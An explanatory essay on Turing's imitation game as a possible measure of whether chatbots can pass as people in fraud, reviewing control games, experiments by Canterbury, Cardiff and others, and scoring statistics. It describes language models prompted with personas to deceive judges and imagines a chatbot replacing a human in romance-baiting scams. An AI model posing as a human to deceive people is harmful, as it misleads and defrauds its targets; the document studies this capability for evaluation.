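# Turing's Imitation Game as a Test of Whether Chatbots Can Pass as People in Fraud

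## Turing's three-player game and its use as a test for fraud

The imitation game is a test in which a person exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and then says which is which. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), a paper on whether machines can think, and most people now call it the Turing test. Some researchers think the share of questioners who mistake a chatbot for a person might also give early warning of fraud, because a chatbot that fools them could pose as a person in a scam.

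### The game of 1950

Turing's first version of the game has three human players: a man (A), a woman (B), and a judge (C) of either sex, whom Turing called the interrogator. The judge sits in a separate room, knows the two contestants only as X and Y, and puts questions to each of them. The judge must then decide whether X is the man and Y the woman, or the other way round. The judge may not abstain or decide that both are women, so a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

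The man tries to make the judge choose wrongly, and he may lie to do it. In Turing's example, the judge asks about hair length, and the man replies that his hair is shingled (a short women's cut of the period), with the longest strands about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the judge, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to answer truthfully. She can also say that she is the woman and that the judge should ignore the other player, but this doesn't help her because the man can type the same words.

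Turing wanted the answers typewritten, ideally sent by teleprinter, a device that transmits typed text along a wire, so that tone of voice could not help the judge. He also objected in principle to penalising a machine for lacking human skin, and text separates what a contestant can do intellectually from how it looks or sounds. Contestants may boast as much as they like about their charms, strength or heroism, because the judge cannot demand a demonstration. Anyone who deals with a stranger only by text message is in much the same position as the judge.

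Turing asked whether the judge would "decide wrongly as often" when a machine takes the man's part as when the contestants are a man and a woman. He replaced "Can machines think?" with this question because he considered the original too meaningless to discuss. His proposal therefore involves two games. In the control game, a man imitates a woman, and the judges' mistakes set the benchmark. In the machine game, a computer imitates a person, and its result is compared with that benchmark. The natural measure for both is the deception rate, which is the share of games in which the judge decides wrongly, or one minus the judge's accuracy.

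To play well, a machine has to hide its strengths as well as its weaknesses. In one of Turing's examples, the player is asked to add 34957 and 70764. After a pause of about 30 seconds, the player answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing didn't comment on the slip, but people make this kind of mistake when carrying digits. He assumed that the machine's best strategy was to give the answers a man would naturally give. He also conceded that the contest is lopsided, because a man pretending to be a computer would give himself away at once with slow and inaccurate arithmetic.

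Turing's paper leaves many other details of the game open. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, finds four pairings of contestants in it: man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, and machine and man. Turing did not specify the number of judges or a time limit, although he mentioned five minutes of questioning in a forecast. He did not add until 1952 that the judges should not be experts on machines. Anyone who wants to follow him closely therefore assumes that the questioning may last as long as the judge likes and that the judges are not experts.

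Gonçalves takes this looseness as a sign that Turing never meant the game as a practical test. The physicist Ernst Mach described thought experiments as varying the conditions of an imagined case, and Gonçalves reads the 1950 paper that way. But Turing wrote that several judges could take part and that one could compile statistics on how often they were right. He also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his forecast would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment. People have been running versions of it since the early 1990s.

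The historical dispute over what Turing intended matters less for fraud than for the study of thinking, since a researcher who wants to measure deception just needs a procedure that works. But one of Gonçalves's points is still relevant. Turing held in 1951 that arranging a machine's experiences to produce an intended result would be "a gross form of cheating", and Gonçalves infers that a valid machine player must not be specially prepared for the game. A scammer would prepare a chatbot for one specific deception, so a test for fraud has to allow such preparation even if, on Gonçalves's reading, a test for thinking forbids it.

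### One hidden contestant or two

Turing described imitation games on two other occasions. The first, in a 1948 report, involved only chess. Proudfoot, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, quotes the passage, in which a rather poor player faces either another poor player or a "paper machine", a chess program that a person works through by hand, and may find it hard to tell which. Turing said he had done a version of this.

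The second was a radio discussion that the BBC recorded on 10 January 1952 and broadcast twice that month. Turing spoke with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, and the text survives in print as Turing and Braithwaite's *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952). Here a jury replaces the single judge, and each juror questions one hidden contestant at a time. Each juror gives a verdict "quite a number of times", and the hidden contestant is sometimes human. The machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jurors. Turing gave no figure for that proportion, and this version has no control game from which to derive one.

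In the broadcast, Turing allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks" to seem more like a man and let the jurors ask anything, including things that are not really questions, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. He expected it to be at least 100 years before a machine would stand a chance with no questions barred.

Turing also saw a weakness in the two-player game. As Proudfoot (2024) reports in *The Turing Test*, he worried that jurors who dreaded the embarrassment of mistaking a machine for a man might answer "machine" every time "without proper consideration". Any bias toward one answer, whatever its cause, can distort the result. If a suspicious juror who cannot tell people from machines answers "machine" in eight conversations out of ten, a chatbot will pass as human 20% of the time. With a trusting juror who is equally unable to tell but answers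 "person" eight times out of ten, the same chatbot will pass 80% of the time. This difference comes entirely from the jurors' temperaments. Their skill can be measured by subtracting the rate at which they accept the machine as human from the rate at which they accept real people, which gives zero for both jurors.

The three-player game removes most of this problem. The judge knows that exactly one contestant is a machine and has to pick, so a general tendency towards trust or suspicion can't decide the answer, and both of the jurors above would score about 50%. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gives this as one of two reasons for thinking the three-player game is harder for a machine. The other is that the judge can compare the machine's replies directly with a real person's, whereas a judge with a single contestant can only compare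 them with an idea of how people talk. Jones and Bergen add that a machine that does well in the two-player game is easy to mistake for a human, while one that reaches 50% in the three-player game is indistinguishable from a human.

The earlier results they cite fit this. In a two-player experiment, judges took GPT-4 for human in 54% of conversations and GPT-4o in 77%. In three-player experiments with older models, judges identified the machine more than 90% of the time. The contrast is suggestive at best, because the experiments differed in more than the number of players.

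Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that when the test has a fixed length, adding a second contestant leaves fewer exchanges for each, because the judge has to divide the time between two conversations. The honest player's attitude also matters. In Turing's game, that player is there to help the judge. Temtsin and colleagues describe "Human or Not?", an online two-player game that drew about 1.5 million people and more than 10 million two-minute conversations. Players identified its chatbots 60% of the time, but the people in that game could amuse themselves by pretending to be bots. When they did, a wrong verdict about a person revealed little about the machines.

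The two-player game is more like a scam than the three-player game is, because a victim normally deals with one stranger and has no known human to compare them with. But the three-player game gives a number that is easier to interpret.

### Language models and passing as a person

These chatbots run on language models, which are programs that produce text from statistical patterns in other text. Developers train a large network of adjustable numbers on an enormous body of writing until it predicts well how a passage continues, then train it further with feedback that favours some replies over others. The chatbot composes each message from the conversation so far and from a prompt, a set of written instructions that the other party does not see. A persona prompt describes the kind of person the model should pretend to be, for instance a shy student who types carelessly. The same model can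 therefore act as a candid assistant or an impostor, depending on its prompt.

In a scam, passing as a person means that the target keeps believing a human is writing the messages. This belief can matter a great deal in romance-baiting, where the scammer builds an emotional bond by text over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. A victim who realised halfway through that a program had written the messages would probably not invest. But the scammer profits only when the target complies by sending the money or installing the app, and many people who are sure they are talking to a human refuse to do either. Targets also usually have not been told that a machine may be present, whereas a judge in Turing's game has agreed to look for one.

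### The case for the game as a warning sign

Temtsin and colleagues, most of them at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, make the proposal most explicitly. They observe that the skills that make a chatbot pleasant to talk to are equally useful for fraud and political manipulation, and they say no established or mature method exists for evaluating how well chatbots can deceive. They suggest the imitation game could fill part of that gap as a "red flag" that a chatbot can take advantage of people, and they expect the game to become more relevant for monitoring fraud and political influence.

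These are short passages in a paper mostly about machine intelligence, and the team's experiment contained no scam. The lack of a mature method is a reasonable argument for trying the game, but it does not show that the game is a good method. The game is also limited as a red flag, because a low deception rate would be only weak reassurance even if a high one were good reason for alarm. A chatbot that fails to fool a judge who is looking for it may still fool someone who is not.

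Jones and Bergen go further, calling the test "a direct measure of a model's ability to deceive people", by which they mean making people falsely believe that the model is a real person. They warn that models with this ability could spread misinformation or be used for social engineering, the practice of manipulating people into handing over money, passwords or access. They agree with the Canterbury team on this use of the test, even though the two groups disagree about whether any machine has passed it yet.

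On that narrow definition, "direct" is nearly right, because the game records whether people mistake a machine for a person without using a proxy. Two things weaken the claim. First, judges must choose even when undecided, so a deception rate of 50% could mean that the machine completely convinced half of them or that all of them were guessing. A convinced target may behave very differently from an unsure one when asked for money. Jones and Bergen asked their judges how confident they were, which helps to separate the two cases. Second, a fraud normally depends on further false beliefs, such as that the stranger is fond of the victim or that the investment exists, and the game does not measure these.

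Four conditions would have to hold for a score in the game to predict success in a scam. The machine in the experiment would have to resemble the one a scammer would use, in its instructions as well as its underlying model. A machine that passes as a person under the judge's questioning would also have to keep passing over weeks of messages. The judges would have to be about as hard to fool as a scammer's targets, even though the judges know that a machine is present and the targets do not. And taking the machine for a person would have to make people appreciably more likely to do what it asks.

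## The man-imitates-woman game as a control

A deception rate is hard to interpret on its own. If judges mistake a chatbot for a person in 40% of games, the chatbot may be a good impostor, or the judges may have been careless. Turing's control game, in which a man imitates a woman, provides a comparison by measuring how often the same kind of judge is fooled by a human impostor.

### How the control works

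An experimenter first runs many rounds with a man as the impostor and a woman as the honest player, and records the deception rate, *h*. The experimenter then replaces the man with a machine, changes as little else as possible, and records the new rate, *m*. The machine does well if *m* is at least as high as *h*. Turing wrote only that the judge should err "as often", which Proudfoot takes to mean no less often, so a machine that fools more judges than the men do also does well.

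Comparing the machine with men only partly corrects for careless judges. Suppose attentive judges would be wrong in 20% of games against a certain machine and 40% of games against men. If 30% of the judges pick at random without reading the answers, the deception rates are 29% for the machine and 43% for the men. If 60% pick at random, the rates are 38% and 46%. The machine has gained nine points without getting any better, but it still trails the men, so the comparison gives the right answer where the raw score would mislead. However, the gap has shrunk from 14 points to 8, which a small experiment could easily miss. If all the judges guess, both rates are 50% and any machine will match the men. An experimenter therefore still needs separate evidence that the judges were trying.

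The control also accounts for a difficult channel. If typed text or very short answers make every impostor harder to catch, both the man and the machine pass more often. An honest player who gives dull or grudging answers also makes the impostor's job easier, whether the impostor is the man or the machine. The control accounts for this only if the experimenter recruits the honest players for both games from the same pool and gives them the same reason to make an effort.

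Jones and Bergen treat a 50% success rate as the mark of a machine that judges cannot tell from a person. That benchmark doesn't account for the judges' skill or for how hard the deception is for a human being. If men who pose as women fool the judges 30% of the time, a machine that manages 35% has beaten the men, even though it is well short of 50%. In *The Genius of the 'Original Imitation Game' Test*, Sterrett gives a starker case, in which the man succeeds in 1% of his rounds and the machine in 3%, so the machine is the better impostor although both are poor. Sterrett argues that the comparison controls for the judge's skill, since a discerning judge will catch both impostors and a gullible one will let both through. Without the control, the human contestant only has to answer naturally while the machine has to impersonate someone, which in Sterrett's view gives the human an unfair advantage.

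### What the machine is supposed to imitate

Commentators disagree about what Turing wanted the machine to do once it took the man's place. On the literal reading, the machine tries to pass as a woman, as the man did. On the standard reading, it tries to pass as a human being, and the judge has to say which contestant is the machine.

The 1950 paper gives some support to both readings. Turing first said that a machine takes the man's part and mentioned no other change, which suggests that the woman stays and the judge is still looking for her. A few pages later he restated the question with a man as the honest player. Saygin, Cicekli and Akman, in *Turing Test*, a survey of the debate's first 50 years, point out that the woman is missing from this version, although Turing never says that anyone's objective has changed. They consider the text ambiguous and also note that Turing's sample questions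 concern poetry, arithmetic and chess, which few people would ask about to find out someone's sex.

In an introduction to Turing's paper, the philosopher Jack Copeland calls it unlikely that Turing wanted the machine to impersonate a woman. He cites the later passage in which the honest player is a man, Turing's 1951 description of the aim as finding out whether a computer could "imitate a brain", and Turing's statement in the 1952 broadcast that the machine had to pretend to be a man. The broadcast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the jury version it describes has no control game and Turing may have changed the design. *Turing's Rules for the Imitation Game* (Piccinini, 2003) also defends the standard reading, and Proudfoot is persuaded by the case that Copeland, Piccinini and the philosopher James Moor make for it.

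More usefully, Copeland separates the machine's task from the scoring. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges had called the man-imitates-woman game a red herring. Copeland replies that the game is part of the scoring protocol. On his reading, the machine imitates a human being, and its success is judged against the man's success at imitating a woman. Proudfoot scores the test in the same way, and Temtsin and colleagues used Copeland's protocol in their experiment.

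Sterrett (2000), in *Turing's two tests for intelligence*, reads Turing's paper as containing two separate tests that he wrongly presented as equivalent. One uses the man-imitates-woman game as a control, so man and machine both try to impersonate a woman. The other has a machine and a man but no control, and its result depends directly on the judge's skill. Sterrett argues that the test with the control is better, but makes no claim about which one Turing meant.

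Saygin and colleagues reach a similar view of the design by asking why Turing included a woman. The man and the machine both have to pretend to be one, so she provides a neutral point for comparing them. The machine only has to do as well against her as the man did.

In *Imitation Game*, Bishop (2010) also mentions a version in which the machine and a man play in the same round, both pretending to be a woman. Here 50% would be a sensible benchmark, because it would mean that the judge found them equally convincing. But the judge would never see answers from a woman playing as herself.

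The textual evidence leans towards the reading that Turing meant the machine to imitate a human being, not specifically a woman, but that version is probably not the better experiment for studying fraud.

### Two impostors in the same false role

A romance-baiting operation might have a man write to victims as a 34-year-old woman with a small business, and whoever runs it may want to know whether a chatbot could do his job. An experiment that follows the literal reading of Turing's game comes close to answering this, because the man and the machine play the same woman to the same kind of judge. If the machine deceives judges as often as the man does, the operation would lose little credibility by replacing him. The man might deceive judges in well under 50% of games, so a chatbot that they catch in most games could still be as convincing as he is.

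The machine has to pass as both a person and a woman, while the man only has to pass as a woman. This difference is right for a fraud test, even if it might seem unfair in a test of thinking, because a chatbot that plays a woman in a scam also has to pass as both.

On the standard reading, with Copeland's scoring, the man hides his sex and the machine hides that it is a machine. If each fools 40% of the judges, these judges find the two deceptions about equally hard to detect. The man's score gives some sense of scale for the machine's, but because the two are hiding different things, the comparison doesn't show whether the machine would play the woman as well as the man does.

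The judge's question also differs. A judge who has to pick out the machine must know that there is one, but a judge who has to pick out the woman can be unaware of it, as a scam victim usually is. In the literal version that Piccinini describes, the judge doesn't know the test's real purpose.

Sterrett says explicitly that another aspect of human life could replace gender in the game, provided that impostors have to notice which of their natural answers would expose them, suppress those answers and invent better ones. Sterrett's example is *To Tell the Truth*, a television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person and four panellists had to find the real one. In one episode the contestants claimed to be a professional sponge diver. A panellist asked an impostor about the most dangerous enemy underwater, and he replied that it was the divers' own carelessness. When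 pressed to name a living creature, he named sharks and barracuda, then added that nothing was really dangerous. Three of the four panellists voted for him.

His answer could be wrong as long as it satisfied people who knew no more about sponge diving than he did. A victim who asks a supposed oil-rig engineer about life offshore is often no better able to check the reply.

A control for fraud could therefore keep the structure of Turing's game but change the role being imitated. The honest player would be a real engineer, and a human impostor and a machine would take turns claiming to be one. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) uses a related design in which people and a machine imitate one particular individual. An experiment with a simulated scam can use human operators as its control.

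### How often men pass as women

Turing gave no figures for the control game. Adam, Hershberg and colleagues (2004), in *Testing the Turing Test*, ran it without a machine. Fourteen men and 14 women gave written answers to the same 15 questions, which the team had picked from a larger pool because they helped to expose men. The women answered truthfully, and the men tried to pass as women. An aide paired each man's answers with a woman's, and ten female judges read the pairs and picked out the man's. They were right 58% of the time on average, so the deception rate was 42%.

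Adam and colleagues concluded that men fail the Turing test, but they held the men to a standard of 50%. Under Turing's scoring the men cannot fail, because their result is the standard. A machine that took their place would have to fool the judges in at least 42% of cases.

That figure is imprecise. The paper's statistics imply a margin of about nine percentage points either way, so the long-run rate for judges like these could be anywhere from about 33% to 51%. The judges' advantage over chance is significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that they might have done worse than chance. These calculations also account only for variation between judges, but the men varied a good deal too. Judges always identified the man in one pair and never did in another, which would seldom happen if they were guessing at random. Part of the difference may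 be due to the women, since a woman who is honest but unconvincing helps the man. But if some men are much better impostors than others, a criminal operation would keep the good ones, and the average volunteer would be the wrong benchmark.

Adam and colleagues suspect that the judges were detecting lies more than poor imitation. The size of the effect resembles what psychologists find when they ask people to spot liars, and even a man who knew what a woman's life is like might give himself away because he was lying. They suggest giving the machine an imitation task that does not require it to cheat. This makes sense for a test of thinking but would ruin a test for fraud, which has to involve lying. If people give themselves away in writing when they lie and chatbots don't, chatbots have a real advantage as scammers, and a control with a lying human is a good way to test for that.

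The Cardiff sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans have run the game on a much larger scale, as a way of measuring how well one social group understands another. In the method that Collins, Evans and colleagues (2017), in *The Imitation Game and the Nature of Mixed Methods*, describe, the judge and the honest player belong to one group and the impostor comes from outside it. The researchers ask judges to ignore signs of lying and look only at how well each contestant knows the group's way of life. Their score is the pass rate:

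pass rate = 1 − (right verdicts − wrong verdicts) / all verdicts

The pass rate is 0% when judges are always right and 100% when they are right only half the time. If every judge commits to an answer, the pass rate is twice the deception rate.

One of their projects, with students at the University of Granada in Spain, included Turing's control game. Men posed as women for female judges, and women posed as men for male judges. The opening stage supplied the questions and the honest players' answers. To test whether it mattered who played this stage, the team ran it once with individuals and once with groups of four who discussed what to write. Another 537 participants then wrote the impostors' answers, and 130 judges read the finished dialogues. Among female judges, the pass rate was half as high with the groups' material as with the individuals'. Male judges were also significantly harder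 to fool with the groups' material. A second round of games six months later gave similar results.

Both conditions drew on the same pool of impostors and the same pool of judges, but the questions and the honest players' answers differed. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences, but together they halved the benchmark among female judges. An experimenter therefore cannot take *h* from another study, and the 42% that Adam and colleagues found is not a general figure for how well men pass as women. A machine would look worse than it was if it faced probing questions and the men had faced easy ones, and better than it was if the questions were swapped.

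### Impostors who know the part

Other games from Cardiff show how much the benchmark depends on the impostor's background. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) argue that people can learn to talk like members of a group by talking with them for a long time, without ever doing what the group does. They call this fluency interactional expertise. Colour-blind people have it for colour because they have listened to others talk about colour all their lives, whereas people with normal vision have no such experience of talk among the colour-blind.

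This gives a prediction for each direction of the game. When colour-blind people pose as people with normal vision, judges should do no better than guess (the researchers' "chance condition"). When people with normal vision pose as colour-blind, judges should find them out (the "identify condition"). The group began games on colour-blindness and on perfect pitch, the ability to recognise a musical note by ear, in 2004. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006) reported the expected pattern, in which judges could tell pretenders from a group's full members only when the pretenders were not well versed in the group's language. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes Collins as calling the colour-blindness game the best known of the Cardiff experiments.

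In 2007 the researchers moved on to blindness because they doubted their own hypothesis and hoped to find where it failed. To their surprise, it held. Blind players passed as sighted at a rate of 86%, against 13% for sighted players who posed as blind. If these are pass rates as defined above, the blind players fooled the judges in about 43% of games and the sighted players in 6% or 7%. Few people took part, but the difference is very large. A machine with a deception rate of 20% would do much better than the sighted players and much worse than the blind ones.

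Straight men who posed as gay for gay judges fell in between, with pass rates of 65% in Cardiff and 58% in Wrocław, Poland, or deception rates of roughly 33% and 29%. The difference between the cities was not statistically significant, even though Polish judges asked far more about coming out and British judges asked more about sex, so similar benchmarks can come from quite different conversations.

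Long exposure to a group can make someone very good at passing as a member. Collins spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves, then answered technical questions as if he were one of them. Nine physicists compared his answers with those of a real colleague. Seven could not tell which was which, and the other two thought Collins was the real physicist.

The volunteers in the gender games had much less preparation than a professional scammer can get. The men in the experiment by Adam and colleagues filled in one questionnaire, and the Granada impostors answered one set of questions in an online survey. A professional scammer may play the same woman every day for months and can learn from each victim who stops replying. Volunteers therefore probably set the benchmark too low for fraud. A machine that matches them may still be less convincing than a working criminal, so warnings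 based on this comparison would tend to come too early.

A language model can be compared to Collins's impostors because it has absorbed a great deal of other people's talk without living their lives. Collins resisted this comparison for computers in the 1990s. He agreed that someone could become fluent without sharing the physical experiences of the people around them, but held that computers could not be intelligent because they could not take part in social life. Even if he was right about intelligence, a machine may not need to take part in social life to pass in a short text exchange.

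Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in a Finnish-language version of the sociological game. Each of 36 judges questioned the model alongside a human player. Seventeen judges were right, 16 were wrong, and the researchers counted the other 3 as undecided because they had rated themselves uncertain. The pass rate was about 97%.

The judges' reasons point to a deeper weakness in Copeland's scoring, which is that spotting a machine takes different clues from spotting a man imitating a woman. Many of the Finnish judges relied on style, especially colloquial language, and when they did they were wrong more often than right. They seem to have done best when they tested for things that language models are known to do well or badly, although the evidence was only suggestive. Knowing what language models do well or badly doesn't help a judge tell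 a man from a woman.

Sterrett's argument that the control removes the effect of the judge's skill therefore holds only for skills that help equally in both games, such as reading carefully. Suppose one set of judges knows chatbots well but is easily fooled about gender. Men might deceive them in 45% of games and the machine in 20%. With judges who have the opposite strengths, the men might succeed in 30% of games and the machine in 40%. The machine fails with the first set and passes with the second, though neither it nor the men have changed. The problem is smaller if man and machine both pose as women, because the judge is looking for a woman in both games. But a judge who uses chatbots every day may still recognise the machine.

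The Finnish experiment also shows how easily a human benchmark can mislead. Segersven and Henttonen had expected their judges to catch the model, partly because earlier games had found that even Finnish Somalis who grew up in Finland struggled to pass as members of the Finnish majority. The model passed easily, but it only had to seem human in Finnish, while the Finnish Somalis had to pass as people from a different background. A fair comparison would require giving the model the same task, with judges looking for a member of the majority rather than a machine.

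## Both games run side by side, and how the result is scored

The Canterbury team that proposed the imitation game as a red flag for fraud has also run Turing's two games side by side, with the same software and procedure for both. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) first reported the experiment in the preprint *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, which they revised in August 2026 as *A Rigorous Turing Test*. The machine did so badly that every common way of scoring the game leads to the same verdict. A closer contest would be much harder to judge, and the Canterbury counts are convenient for showing why.

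### How the team ran the two games

Temtsin and colleagues registered their plan in advance and recruited 210 people from the university for 42 games of each kind. A control game needs three people, and a machine game needs two because a program takes the impostor's place. The team excluded ten games, five of each kind, eight because a player had misunderstood the role and two because OpenAI's servers had failed. That left 185 people in 37 control games and 37 machine games, and nobody played twice.

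The judge sat in one room with two laptops marked PlayerA and PlayerB, one for each contestant. The contestants sat in another room, and in the control game a temporary wall separated the man from the woman. Players arrived at different waiting areas so that the judge couldn't see the contestants in the corridor and later ask what they were wearing. The man came in only after the woman had sat down. Anyone who knew another player had to join a different game.

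Each player first read the rules on screen and answered a question about which role they had. They then practised on a dummy chatbot with a handful of stock lines, such as "Go All Blacks!" (New Zealand's rugby team). During this warm-up, the judges got used to running two conversations at once and rehearsed giving a verdict at least twice. Because the dummy obviously repeated itself, the practice was unlikely to teach them much about spotting a real impostor.

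The judge wrote first and had to wait for each reply before sending another message. The game had no time limit. To finish, the judge stuck a paper note on each laptop. The notes read "Man" and "Woman" in the control game and "Computer" and "Human" in the machine game. Because there was only one note of each kind, the judge could not abstain or give both contestants the same identity, as Turing's rules require. The verdict became final when the judge left the room and closed the door.

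Psychology students received course credit, and everyone else received a voucher worth 10 New Zealand dollars. The paper mentions no bonus for a correct verdict or a successful deception, so the men had less reason to try hard than a scammer does. The machine was GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI released in late 2023, and its prompt told it to be a Canterbury student.

Judges correctly identified the man in 16 of the 37 control games (43%) and the machine in 36 of the 37 machine games (97%). One sentence in the results of the 2026 version swaps the labels of the two games. The 2025 preprint labels them correctly, and its discussion section gives the same percentages.

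The paper also contains a small arithmetic error in its odds ratio, which is the odds of a right verdict in the machine game divided by the odds in the control game. The paper gives this ratio as 42.86, but the odds were 36 to 1 and 16 to 21, so it should be about 47. The coefficient for the type of game in the paper's statistical model, 3.856, also converts to about 47. The error probably came from rounding the percentages of right verdicts to 97% and 43% before calculating the odds, which gives exactly 42.86. It is harmless, since the 95% interval for the ratio runs from roughly 6 to 380.

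### Deception rates and their precision

The men deceived 21 of 37 judges, a deception rate of 57%, and the machine deceived one of 37, or 3%. Another 37 judges would probably have given somewhat different figures. A 95% interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, and ranges calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 experiments.

The textbook method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, but it works badly with small samples and extreme rates. For the machine it would give a range from −2.5% to 8%, and a deception rate cannot be negative. The Wilson interval avoids this. If *r* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of games, its two ends are:

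[*r* + 1.96²/2*n* ± 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + 1.96²/4*n*²)] / (1 + 1.96²/*n*)

This gives a range of 41% to 71% for the men and 0.5% to 14% for the machine. The ranges are far apart, so chance does not plausibly explain the machine's poor result. But the men's range is 30 points wide, so 57% is a very rough benchmark.

The simplest way to compare the games is to subtract one deception rate from the other:

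difference = *m* − *h*

The result is *m* − *h*, the machine's deception rate minus the human impostor's, so a negative number means that the machine did worse. GPT-4-Turbo scored −54 percentage points against the men, and combining the two Wilson intervals gives a range from −69 to −35.

The games the team discarded could not have changed this. If the machine had won all five of its discarded games, it would have deceived 6 of 42 judges, or 14%. Its single success also doesn't show that it convinced anyone. If one judge in 20 had picked at random and the rest had always been right, the expected deception rate would have been 2.5%, almost exactly what the team found.

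A more serious weakness is that the two games used different groups of students, partly because the team excluded a different kind of expert from each. In the control game, 55% of players studied computer or data science, and their average age was 27. In the machine game, the largest group was psychology students, at 42%, and the average age was 22. The difference in results could partly reflect who played each game. This hardly matters when the gap is 54 points, but it would matter a lot if the gap were five. An experimenter who expected a close result would do better to recruit everyone from one pool and assign them to the games at random.

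The intervals account for chance variation in which judges and contestants took part, but not for differences between models or prompts, because every machine game used the same model with the same prompt. The 14% is therefore an upper limit only for that machine player, and another prompt could give a much higher rate.

### A measure of the judges' sensitivity

Percentages are hard to compare between the two-player and three-player games. Subtracting one acceptance rate from the other corrects for suspicious or trusting judges in the two-player game, but the meaning of a ten-point difference depends on where it falls on the scale. Judges who improve from 87% to 97% accuracy have eliminated most of their errors, while those who improve from 50% to 60% are still wrong 40% of the time.

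Psychologists who study perception use a measure called d′ ("d-prime") for this problem. It assumes that how genuine contestants seem to the judge follows one bell curve for honest players and another for impostors. The value of d′ is how much more genuine the average honest player seems than the average impostor, in standard deviations. At zero the judge can only guess, and at 3 the two curves barely overlap.

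In the three-player game, the judge compares two impressions and picks the contestant who seems more genuine. The gap between the two impressions averages d′. It also varies more than either impression alone, by a factor of √2, because both of them vary. The judge is right whenever the gap favours the honest player, which leads to this formula:

d′ = √2 × z(accuracy)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Accuracy of 60% gives a d′ of 0.36, 76% gives 1.0 and 90% gives 1.8. The Canterbury results look like this:

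| | Control game | Machine game |
|---|---|---|
| Impostor | A man | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Right verdicts | 16 of 37 | 36 of 37 |
| Deception rate | 57% | 3% |
| 95% interval | 41% to 71% | 0.5% to 14% |
| d′ | −0.24 | 2.72 |
| 95% interval for d′ | −0.80 to 0.33 | 1.5 to 3.7 |

The negative figure in the control game means judges took the man for the woman slightly more often than they recognised the woman. Its interval includes zero, so the judges may have been unable to tell the two apart.

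The measure d′ is most useful for comparing experiments with different formats. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-player game in which judges took GPT-4 for a person in 54% of five-minute conversations and took real people for people in 67%. In a two-player game, d′ is the z value of the second percentage minus that of the first, here 0.34. If equally sensitive judges had faced a person and GPT-4 together, they would have chosen correctly about 59% of the time. GPT-4's 54% in the two-player game therefore corresponds to a deception rate of about 41% in the three-player game.

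The Canterbury judges were far more sensitive than that, with a d′ of 2.72 against GPT-4-Turbo, a closely related model. The formula already allows for the advantage of seeing two contestants at once, so the number of contestants is unlikely to explain the gap between the experiments. GPT-4-Turbo may have been easier to catch at Canterbury because the two teams gave their machines different prompts, or because only the Canterbury judges could question for as long as they liked.

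At the extremes, d′ becomes unstable. If one more Canterbury judge had been wrong about the machine, d′ would have fallen from 2.72 to 2.27, and if every judge had been right, it would have been infinite. It also relies on the bell-curve assumption, which cannot be tested with 37 verdicts. For a single three-player experiment, the deception rate and its interval give the same information with fewer assumptions.

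### Three benchmarks for passing

Researchers have used three benchmarks to decide whether a machine has passed. The lowest comes from Turing's forecast that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning, which means a deception rate of at least 30%. In 2014, the University of Reading relied on this forecast when it announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test.

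Temtsin and colleagues call it a misreading to treat Turing's 30% forecast as the criterion for passing, and Wellyanto and colleagues also separate the two. Turing's 1950 paper supports them, since the forecast is only about how far he expected machines to get by about the year 2000. The figure is also a poor standard for deception, because judges who are right 70% of the time can still tell the contestants apart fairly well (d′ = 0.74). Jones and colleagues call the 30% benchmark arbitrary.

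The usual alternative is 50%, the error rate of a judge who guesses by tossing a coin. It dates from at least 1994, when the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot competition, began offering $25,000 for a program that convinced half of its jury. *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test* (Giunti, 2025) also uses 50% as the threshold for the three-player game. On this scale, Turing's forecast of 30% is three-fifths of the way to a perfect imitation.

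In a two-player game, a 50% pass rate does not by itself show that judges can't tell a chatbot from a person. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, tested GPT-4 with many prompts, and judges took the most successful version for a person in 49.7% of 855 games. The same judges judged real people to be human in 66% of games, so as a group they could still tell the difference.

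Jones and Bergen therefore consider a stricter standard for the two-player game, under which judges should accept the machine as often as they accept people. No machine in their experiment met it. The standard is unfair in the way Sterrett objected to, since only the machine has to deceive the judge. It would also fall as chatbots improve, even if the people being judged stayed the same, because Jones and Bergen expect better chatbots to make judges more suspicious of any stranger and so mistake more real people for machines.

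Turing's control avoids both problems, because the man also has to deceive and better chatbots will not directly change how often he succeeds. But the experimenter has to measure the man's success rate, which introduces a margin of error that the exact benchmarks of 30% and 50% don't have. The Canterbury men's rate, for example, could be anywhere from 41% to 71%.

GPT-4-Turbo fails by all three standards, since even the top of its interval, 14%, is less than half of the lowest benchmark, 30%. The choice of standard would matter for a better machine. A machine that deceived 45% of the Canterbury judges would pass the 30% standard but fail the 50% one. It would also fall short of the men's observed rate of 57%, though it might still exceed their true rate.

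At Canterbury, the control moved the threshold very little, because the men did about as well as chance would predict. Its main use was to rule out the objection that the machine scored 3% because no impostor could survive unlimited questioning by text. The men were impostors too, and they did very well with the same software and equally unlimited questions. But they were hiding something different from what the machine was hiding, so their success doesn't show that a machine with the right prompt could have done as well.

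Because the men's result did not differ significantly from chance, Temtsin and colleagues suggest that an experimenter working under similar conditions could skip the control and use 50% instead, which would save considerable time and effort.

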